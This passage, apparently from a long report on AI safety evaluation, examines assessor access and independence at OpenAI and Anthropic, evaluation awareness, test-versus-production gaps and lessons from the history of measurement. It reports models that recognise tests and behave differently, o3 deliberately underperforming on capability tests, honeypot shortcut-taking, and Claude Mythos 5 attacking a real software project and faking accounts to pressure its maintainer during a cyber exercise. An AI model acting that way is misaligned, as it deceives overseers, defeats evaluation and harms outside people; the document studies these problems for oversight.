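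The index had no information on outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. All the access in the table counts as black-box under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, including access to model versions without safety training. xAI allowed the longest tests but didn't name the testers, so readers can't judge their competence or ask them what they found.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The company links these agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on two news reports, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement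 with four firms*.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, available reasoning traces and rewards from training, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that existing tests missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
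| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

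This is much deeper access than the index recorded a year earlier, but less than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026, reposted by HeadTopics), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

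Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but this criticism rests on OpenAI's own footnote. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned that OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

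The four assessors have different tasks, so only one would check each claim, and only for the models and periods in the agreement. If all four find nothing wrong, that would not amount to four confirmations that OpenAI's models are safe.

An evaluator can also lose access it had for earlier models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026. According to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic declined to give the UK institute access before the release but gave access to similar US organisations. ITPro describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

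Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected the US government had asked for this, but nobody had confirmed it and Anthropic declined to comment. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). That makes the officials' suspicion about Mythos 5.1 more plausible, but doesn't confirm it.

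Losing a tester weakens a pass even if the remaining testers do what they did before. Suppose American testers detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and British testers, working independently, detect it 50% of the time. Together they miss it 10% of the time, while the Americans alone miss it 20% of the time. The loss would be smaller if both used similar methods. The UK institute also couldn't simply test Mythos 5.1 after launch, as it could a public model, because only approved partners had access.

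### When testers find more failures

Wider access makes a pass stronger if the rest of the protocol stays the same, because the assessor had more ways to find a danger and still found none. It also makes failure counts misleading. Suppose last year's model had 40 serious flaws and testers with black-box access found 30% of them, or 12. This year's model has 25, and testers with deeper access find 80%, or 20. Reported flaws have risen by two thirds, although the new model has over a third fewer flaws than the old one.

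The assessor can correct this trend by recording the least access needed to find each flaw. About 30% of this year's 25 flaws, or seven or eight, would have been visible with last year's access, which is an improvement on last year's 12. Alternatively, the developer can give the assessor the same deep access to last year's model. The assessor would find about 32 flaws in the old model, compared with 20 in the new one.

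A product can get safer even as testers find more failures in it, because the developer can fix them. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. An attack using them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

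More access doesn't help much if the assessor can't use it. Three outside researchers investigated July's Hugging Face break-in and had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If the researchers had found no problem, that finding would have been weaker evidence than their access to so many records suggests.

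An assessor with deeper access may also be examining a narrower question. METR's new assessment covers one training run, so a clean result can't replace an earlier finding about the finished model. Better access can also help an assessor rule out false alarms, for example by allowing time to rerun a suspicious result. A fall in reported failures therefore doesn't prove that systems have improved either.

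### Who pays, who chooses and who can withhold

The assessor's independence is part of the protocol because a developer with influence over the assessor can change what readers see without changing the test. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has some reason to avoid upsetting the client.

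OpenAI also chose the four assessors. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers them good choices but thinks Goodfire's work looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it deserves less weight than an outside audit.

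The power to withhold results matters most for a certification. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require the company's written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but under such a contract, an assessor who found a danger before release would need OpenAI's permission to warn the public.

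Apollo negotiated better terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that, so readers at least know that something is missing.

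Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI also asked that assessors give developers time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when a finding would help attackers. The report should then give the results from before and after the fix, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and an assessor who works for several companies could carry one company's methods to another. A version without safeguards is also dangerous to handle. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations in which safeguards were reduced, including one run by the UK institute.

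Cost also limits outside testing. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results, and changed the procedure in response. Such a review is cheaper than an independent test but supports a weaker claim, because the reviewers depend on the company's own runs.

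Charnock and colleagues think practices from other industries can deal with most of these problems. Assessors can work on site or through an interface that never releases the weights. The company can log what they do and give them accounts that expire. It can also appoint one person to coordinate the work, which saves staff time.

These measures address the security concern better than they do the objection to approved contacts. A company can protect its secrets by controlling what assessors take away, but if it also chooses whom they talk to, the assessors are less likely to meet an employee who knows about a problem.

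### What a report needs to disclose

In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it specify the exact model version, the safeguards in place during the test, how they elicited the model's capabilities, the number of runs, and the uncertainty in the results. They also report how much time staff had to interpret the results before release. Readers can then check whether two passes concern similar systems tested under similar conditions.

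To compare passes from outside assessors, a reader also needs to know:

- how the tested version differs from the released one;
- what access the assessor had and for how long, and what it requested but didn't get;
- who chose and paid the assessor;
- who could change or block the report, and what they removed;
- which findings depended on access that earlier assessors lacked.

An assessor may need permission to disclose even this much. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the terms of the agreement are confidential. Apollo's agreement explicitly allows it to describe the conditions and limits of its work, and other assessors could insist on the same clause before they start.

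## Can a protocol that never changes lose its meaning?

Even if an assessor freezes the tasks, harness, scoring rule, threshold and terms of access, the meaning of a pass can change because the models keep changing. A behavioural test is informative only while a model's behaviour in the test tracks its behaviour in use. A new model can recognise the test and behave differently during it, even if no task has leaked.

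### How recognition changes a score

Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in a share *u* of real cases. It recognises a share *r* of the test cases as a test, and takes the shortcut in a share *a* of those. If it treats the other test cases like real ones, its expected rate in the test is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*u*.

Let *u* be 30% and *a* be 5%. A model that recognises one test case in five takes the shortcut in 25% of test cases. A successor that recognises four in five takes it in 10%. With a limit of 20%, the first model fails and the second passes, although they are equally dangerous in use.

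The measured rate equals the real one only if the model never recognises the test or if recognising it doesn't change the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the second property evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its written principles for Claude.

More capable models tend to be better at recognizing tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. An environment that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can get better at recognizing tests even when developers don't train them to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that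 it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that was aimed at capabilities and included no alignment tasks.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a figure closer to what an assessor needs. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internals judged that awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out, the card gives little information on whether those choices got better or worse, or by how much, so a reader can't use the 43% to correct the test results.

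A model's recognition of a dangerous-capability test matters if the model then underperforms on purpose. OpenAI told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. The released model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of capability training. An assessor who kept such a test unchanged would get more false passes from the released model than from the earlier version.

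A test can also stop matching how a model is used, even if the model mistakes the test for real work. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a convincing test in which a model builds a company's security systems, although the company will use the model in a different security role. Likewise, a chatbot test unchanged since 2024 reveals little about a successor that customers leave to work alone for hours.

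### Worse in the test than at work

OpenAI has directly measured how models' behaviour differs between tests and real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. They compared six models' results in a safety test about respecting warnings with the models' decisions in comparable situations from anonymised logs of real Codex use.

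Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points depending on the model. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

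Hsu and Arnesen favour the explanation that the models often misjudged what the test was for. In some attempts, the model assumed that the test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction may ignore it because it thinks that is correct. According to Infobae, the models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the right objective, 22.8% of those in which they guessed this opposite one, and 46.1% of attempts overall.

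Those figures show only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Success rose substantially when the agent was told the correct objective and fell substantially when it was told the wrong one. A model's belief about the objective can therefore change the score, at least when the assessor supplies that belief.

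Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret than those in the logs, part of the gap isn't due to awareness. Outsiders can't check this without access to the logs. As with harnesses, finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the bare announcement had no effect.

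For a certification, a test that understates good behaviour makes the safer kind of error, because it fails models that should pass. The gap between test and use is harder to deal with because its size varies between models. A model that scores 50% in the test would respect about 60% of warnings in use if it had the smallest gap in the study, and about 87% if it had the largest. Suppose an assessor wanted 90% in use and lowered the pass mark to 65% to compensate. A model with the smallest gap could then pass while respecting only about 75% of real warnings.

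The score could also rise from one generation to the next without any improvement in conduct. Suppose the model guessed one of the two objectives on every attempt and the success rates above held. A model that guessed correctly 40% of the time would score about 38%. A successor that guessed correctly 80% of the time would score about 54%, even if it treated warnings at work the same way as before.

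OpenAI says that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test is still useful for comparing models. But ranking models correctly is not enough to support a pass mark.

Other studies disagree on the direction of the effect. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, the reverse of what OpenAI's gap might suggest. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing written awareness had at most small effects on open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that detecting a test, behaving differently in it and being steerable were only weakly related.

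Differences in what models infer a test is for may explain some of the disagreement. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, one open model, Qwen3-32B, complied with requests in a safety dataset 24 to 46 points more often when it inferred that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it inferred that the user was testing its boundaries. A single correction for evaluation awareness could not cover both cases.

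### Two analyses of one incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

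On October 23 both organisations published analyses. Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Safe, as They See It*, Anthropic doubts that its newer models had lower rates because they were aware of being tested.

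The institute was less sure. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had already failed at a hacking exercise and could be tempted to attack outsiders. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to find out why.

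| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
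| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 had a much lower attack rate in simulations, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer models did so far more often. Better training and better recognition of tests would both lower the attack rate, so we can't tell from the rate alone which one caused the drop.

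The results of the institute's own replay were also less favourable than Anthropic's figures. The institute restarted models just as Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack. Opus 5.5 never did, but the researchers think this may be partly because it showed more awareness of being in an alignment test. A low rate from one starting point evidently doesn't carry over to another.

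GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate shows another way a frozen test can change its meaning. The model mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its result may reflect a lack of skill. Its two successors in the table attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. An assessor who had passed GPT-5.5 for good behaviour would have certified something closer to incompetence, which disappears as models improve.

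A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that thinks its victims are imaginary may do things it would not do to real ones. The institute nevertheless recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. In the replay, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person, and Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. Believing that a situation is simulated is therefore a poor excuse for harmful behaviour if the model can also mistake the real world for a simulation.

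### When a label starts to matter

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that a harmless detail of a protocol can abruptly become important. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Claude models in a "honeypot", an environment that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Some runs began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

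| Model | Shortcuts without the line | Shortcuts with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a protocol had always included that line and set a limit of 20%, the line would have made little difference to Fable 5.1, which would have failed either way. But it would have turned Fable 5.2's fail into a pass, even though nobody had edited the protocol between the two tests.

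This evidence is very tentative. The author did the work in a couple of days and replaced the original title, which had called the model "very, very paranoid", after a reader's comment. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing a test changes little, because this line also hints at what the test measures. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated far less than Opus 5.5 on the author's honeypots but then cheated on one ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise honeypots in particular.

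### Changing a test to keep its meaning

If a model behaves badly less often when it recognises a test, making the test more realistic can restore the meaning of a pass. In the first example, the newer model took the shortcut in 10% of test cases because it recognised four in five as tests, so a pass no longer meant what it had, even though the procedure was unchanged. If the assessor builds a more convincing environment and the model recognises only one in five again, the rate returns to 25% and the dangerous model fails, as its predecessor did. Bridgman would call this a new test, since the procedure has changed. Under the working criterion, the change preserves the meaning of a pass, because the claim is the same and a false pass is less likely than it would be in the frozen environment.

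OpenAI has evidence that tests can be made more realistic. Its method, deployment simulation, has a new model continue real past conversations while another model imitates the responses of any tools it uses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of evaluation awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in production. In the simulations, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. OpenAI has also built tests from failures it observed in a long-running agent, and says that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

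A more realistic test may differ from the old one in other ways, such as by making the forbidden shortcut more useful. The assessor can check for this by running last year's model on both versions. If that model takes the shortcut in 25% of cases on each, while this year's model takes it in 10% on the old version and 25% on the new one, this year's model probably recognizes the old version as a test. It could still be reacting to another feature of the environment, so the comparison is strong evidence but not proof.

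Tests of dangerous behaviour can also be too realistic to be safe. Live internet access made the institute's July exercise more like real hacking, but it also let Mythos 5 reach real people. According to Anthropic, the institute's cyber tests no longer include such access as standard. That change was necessary, but a model may more easily recognise a test that uses a simulated internet, so a clean result could now be weaker evidence of good behaviour.

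The frozen version is still worth keeping as a second test because it can show that a model has become worse at something its predecessor handled well. NAEP likewise kept one unchanged assessment to track long-term trends. The safety verdict should be based on the more realistic version.

### Checks for drift

The most direct check is to compare test results with matched cases from real use, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between them. This comparison can't be made before a new model's first release, because the model has no production record. Until it has one, the assessor has to assume that its gap resembles its predecessor's, but in OpenAI's study the gaps differed by up to 27 points. Monitors may also miss bad behaviour in production, and safeguards may block it before anyone learns how far the model would have gone.

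Sampling can also miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. Replaying old conversations before release provides evidence earlier but has the same problem. Outside assessors rarely have the developer's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores public conversations as a substitute, but chats are a poor match for an agent's work inside a company's systems.

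An assessor without production data can use paired framings, running the same tasks with and without a statement that this is a test, or with different stated objectives. A large difference, like Fable 5.2's, is a clear warning, but a small one may only mean that the model also recognised the unlabelled version as a test. With the earlier figures, a model that recognises 95% of unlabelled cases takes the shortcut in 6.25% of them and in 5% of labelled ones, a difference of only 1.25 points, even though the real rate is 30%.

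Counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test takes less work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with deployment traffic on this measure, and finds similar rates for the Beam model except in a jailbreak test. It warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. OpenAI had this problem with o3. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in a scenario about falsifying records, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about the test. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

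## How far is AI evaluation from a stable scientific method?

A doctor can compare today's temperature reading with one taken in 1990 on a different thermometer. Temperature has a precise definition, and the makers of both thermometers know their margins of error and calibrate against a shared reference. Scientists who draw conclusions from such readings also fix their plan before they see the data, and other laboratories repeat the work. AI safety evaluation has some of each of these features, but not enough of any for a regulator to treat two passes as comparable without checking.

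### What the tests measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences with the help of 29 experts. About 78% of the papers defined what their test measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, a common problem for qualities such as "harmlessness", so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half the papers offered evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to.

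The papers date from 2024 or earlier and don't cover developers' in-house tests. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Two tests that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order, and capability tests with the same label mostly did. But rankings from "knowledge" tests matched those from "reasoning" tests about as closely as rankings within each group matched each other, so the two labels may stand for one general ability.

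Safety tests did worse, with correlations between rankings often close to zero or negative among tests labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content. An assessor who replaces one refusal test with another may therefore measure a different construct, even though both tests have the same label.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, contains questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model, so reported bias scores could improve from year to year simply because models reason better.

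Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tests with the same answer format were more likely to agree than two tests of the same concept. The sharpest divide was between tests graded by a language model and tests graded in other ways.

Desai and colleagues stress that weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad, because a concept like refusal may have several parts that vary independently. Some tests also worked as their designers intended. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model turns down harmless ones. The study covers only single exchanges that a program can score, so it provides little evidence about agents.

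Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should learn from social scientists, who have long had to measure abstract and disputed concepts. This lets people debate what "bias" means separately from whether a given set of questions measures it.

### Error, references and replication

Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. METR does better by publishing an uncertainty interval with every time horizon, but one of the researchers who developed the measure admits to having no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

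The interval also doesn't account for some choices of method. If METR averaged successful human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean, the averages would be about 25% longer. The kind of task matters much more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks, so "a horizon of five hours" means little unless we know which tasks it refers to.

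Evaluators have no shared reference to compare new tests against. Few benchmarks, if any, have been fully checked to establish what they measure, so a researcher can compare a new test only with tests that may themselves be wrong. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes a common scale for people and AI systems, by analogy with the metre. It warns that even large international school tests underrepresent the world's population, which would distort any claim that a system is at "human level".

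Pre-registration is rarer still. Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". It may matter more here than in most fields, because it is so easy to run one more variant of an AI experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can search through many versions of an experiment without leaving any trace of the search in the final paper.

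Replication is possible when the models and tasks are public. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier collection of benchmark results, on 14 tests. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of them but only 0.25 on the other four, which required freely written answers to match a label exactly. The lower correlation is probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the later study's didn't.

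The average rank correlation of 0.74 is encouraging but thin evidence, though, because only three models appeared in both collections. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The average is roughly what one would get if half the tests gave identical orders and the other half swapped two adjacent models.

Published results that agree can also be less independent than they look. For example, five charts of the same trend may all use one organisation's data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources and that new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the same scale.

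Researchers mostly accept this diagnosis. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It also says that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, which gives developers a reason to want it too. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI measurement "nascent" compared with measurement in the physical and psychological sciences.

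### Difficulties that better habits won't remove

More error bars and more pre-registration would close part of the gap. The rest comes from what evaluators are trying to measure.

A physicist who doubts an old weighing can take the weight out of the safe and weigh it again. When METR revised its test suite, it couldn't retest some old models because companies had withdrawn them. Evaluators could use open-weight models as permanent references, since anyone can keep a copy. But these models tend to be weaker than the best closed models and may be far from the threshold that matters.

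Secret tasks also limit replication, because only the few organisations with access to them can ever repeat the work.

The developer being tested also influences the measurement, because it supplies the model and largely sets the schedule. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days and reduced the scope of its work, but was then given four days. The AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR discloses that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

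Finally, the systems change faster than anyone can validate a test for them. The time horizons METR measures grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026. Suppose the best model has a horizon of two hours when an evaluator starts building a suite with tasks of up to eight hours. If the suite takes nine months to build and check, the best model would by then have a horizon of 12 hours at that pace, longer than any task in the suite. The systems are also becoming more complicated. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that testing groups of agents introduces many more sources of variance.

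### How thermometers became comparable

AI evaluation can't fairly be held to the standard of a finished science, because no science started with stable instruments. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) traces how temperature became measurable. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that when the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments still disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112°C before it boiled. To get a usable fixed point, scientists had to specify the pressure, the vessel and the position of the thermometer, and they eventually measured the steam instead of the water.

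Thermometers that agree at fixed points can still disagree between them. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the book of the same name, reproduces readings from thermometers that all showed 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and one filled with water read 26°C. To find out which was right, scientists needed to know the true temperature, and for that they needed a thermometer they could trust. AI evaluators face the same problem when two hacking tests disagree about a model, because they have no independent way to measure its true hacking ability.

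In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without resolving the circularity. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other when he varied details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because two made with different kinds of glass differed by 6.5 degrees at about 350°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, so Regnault adopted them for high temperatures.

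Evaluators could apply Regnault's test by building two task suites from the same written recipe and checking whether the same models score the same on both. ImageNet would have failed, because the new images that Recht and colleagues collected by the original procedure were harder. A recipe that fails can't support a pass mark without further adjustment, and one that passes may still be flawed, since both suites can miss the same thing.

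Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know is imperfect and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the process isn't viciously circular, because each round makes theory and instruments fit together better. METR partly followed this pattern when it revised its suite, keeping most of the old tasks and running some of the same models on both versions.

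The analogy has a limit. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt similarly consider concepts such as poverty too multifaceted for a single scale. Researchers have to use several measures and choose among them according to the purpose.

Whether a model can complete a particular 32-step network attack can be measured much as temperature can, but whether it "is safe" depends more on how the term is defined, as with poverty. Safety tests agree only weakly with each other, which fits this view. Narrow claims about capability may therefore become comparable over time, but there may never be a single scale of safety.

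### How physicists replaced the kilogram

Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris. It is now defined using the Planck constant, a fixed number in quantum physics. Physicists prepared the change so that hardly anyone would notice it.

The CCM (2013), an international committee of specialists in mass measurement, set the conditions first. At least three independent experiments, using two different methods, had to give consistent values for the constant. None could have an uncertainty above 5 parts in 100 million, and at least one had to have an uncertainty no greater than 2 parts. The laboratories also had to compare their mass standards with the old cylinder as directly as possible. The CCM (2017) later recorded that the requirement for three independent experiments had been met.

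The CGPM (2018), the body that sets the international units, then adopted a value under which the old cylinder still had a mass of one kilogram to within 10 micrograms. BIPM told users in *Information for users about the redefinition of the SI* (2019) that their earlier measurements remained valid within their stated uncertainties. Some units did change slightly, such as the volt, which shifted by about 0.1 parts per million.

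The new instruments still gave different results. *Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition* (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022) reports that laboratories using their own equipment could have differed by up to 70 micrograms. The laboratories therefore agreed to use a shared "consensus value" until their results converge. Every two years, each participating laboratory measures a standard with its own instrument and sends it to the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, which weighs all the standards. The first consensus value, in 2021, changed the mass assigned to the old cylinder by 2 micrograms, a tenth of the stated uncertainty.

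METR's January 2026 revision compares surprisingly well with this. For six of the seven models in its comparison of the two suites, the new estimate lies inside the old 95% interval. For the seventh, GPT-4 1106, it falls outside by less than half a minute. In that sense, the new test agrees with the old one within measurement error.

But results can agree simply because their intervals are wide. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and still fell inside its old interval. The kilogram committee avoided this problem by capping the uncertainty before it counted any results as consistent. For a certification, the cap should depend on the threshold, so that the intervals are narrow enough that a model would rarely pass one version of the test and fail the other.

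METR also had no second laboratory repeating the measurement by another method. The kilogram comparisons show why this matters when laboratories test their own equipment. In the first comparison, the two results with the smallest stated uncertainties were inconsistent, which everyone could see because the BIPM had weighed both standards. When only the developer tests its model, nobody can detect such an inconsistency.

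AI evaluators can now copy the overlap between old and new versions, the limits on error and the exchange of test objects between laboratories from the redefinition of the kilogram, but not its timetable. The committee first recommended conditions for a new kilogram in 2005, and the definition took effect 14 years later. If an AI test took that long to develop, nobody would still be using the systems it was designed for.

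### Searching for failures and certifying their absence

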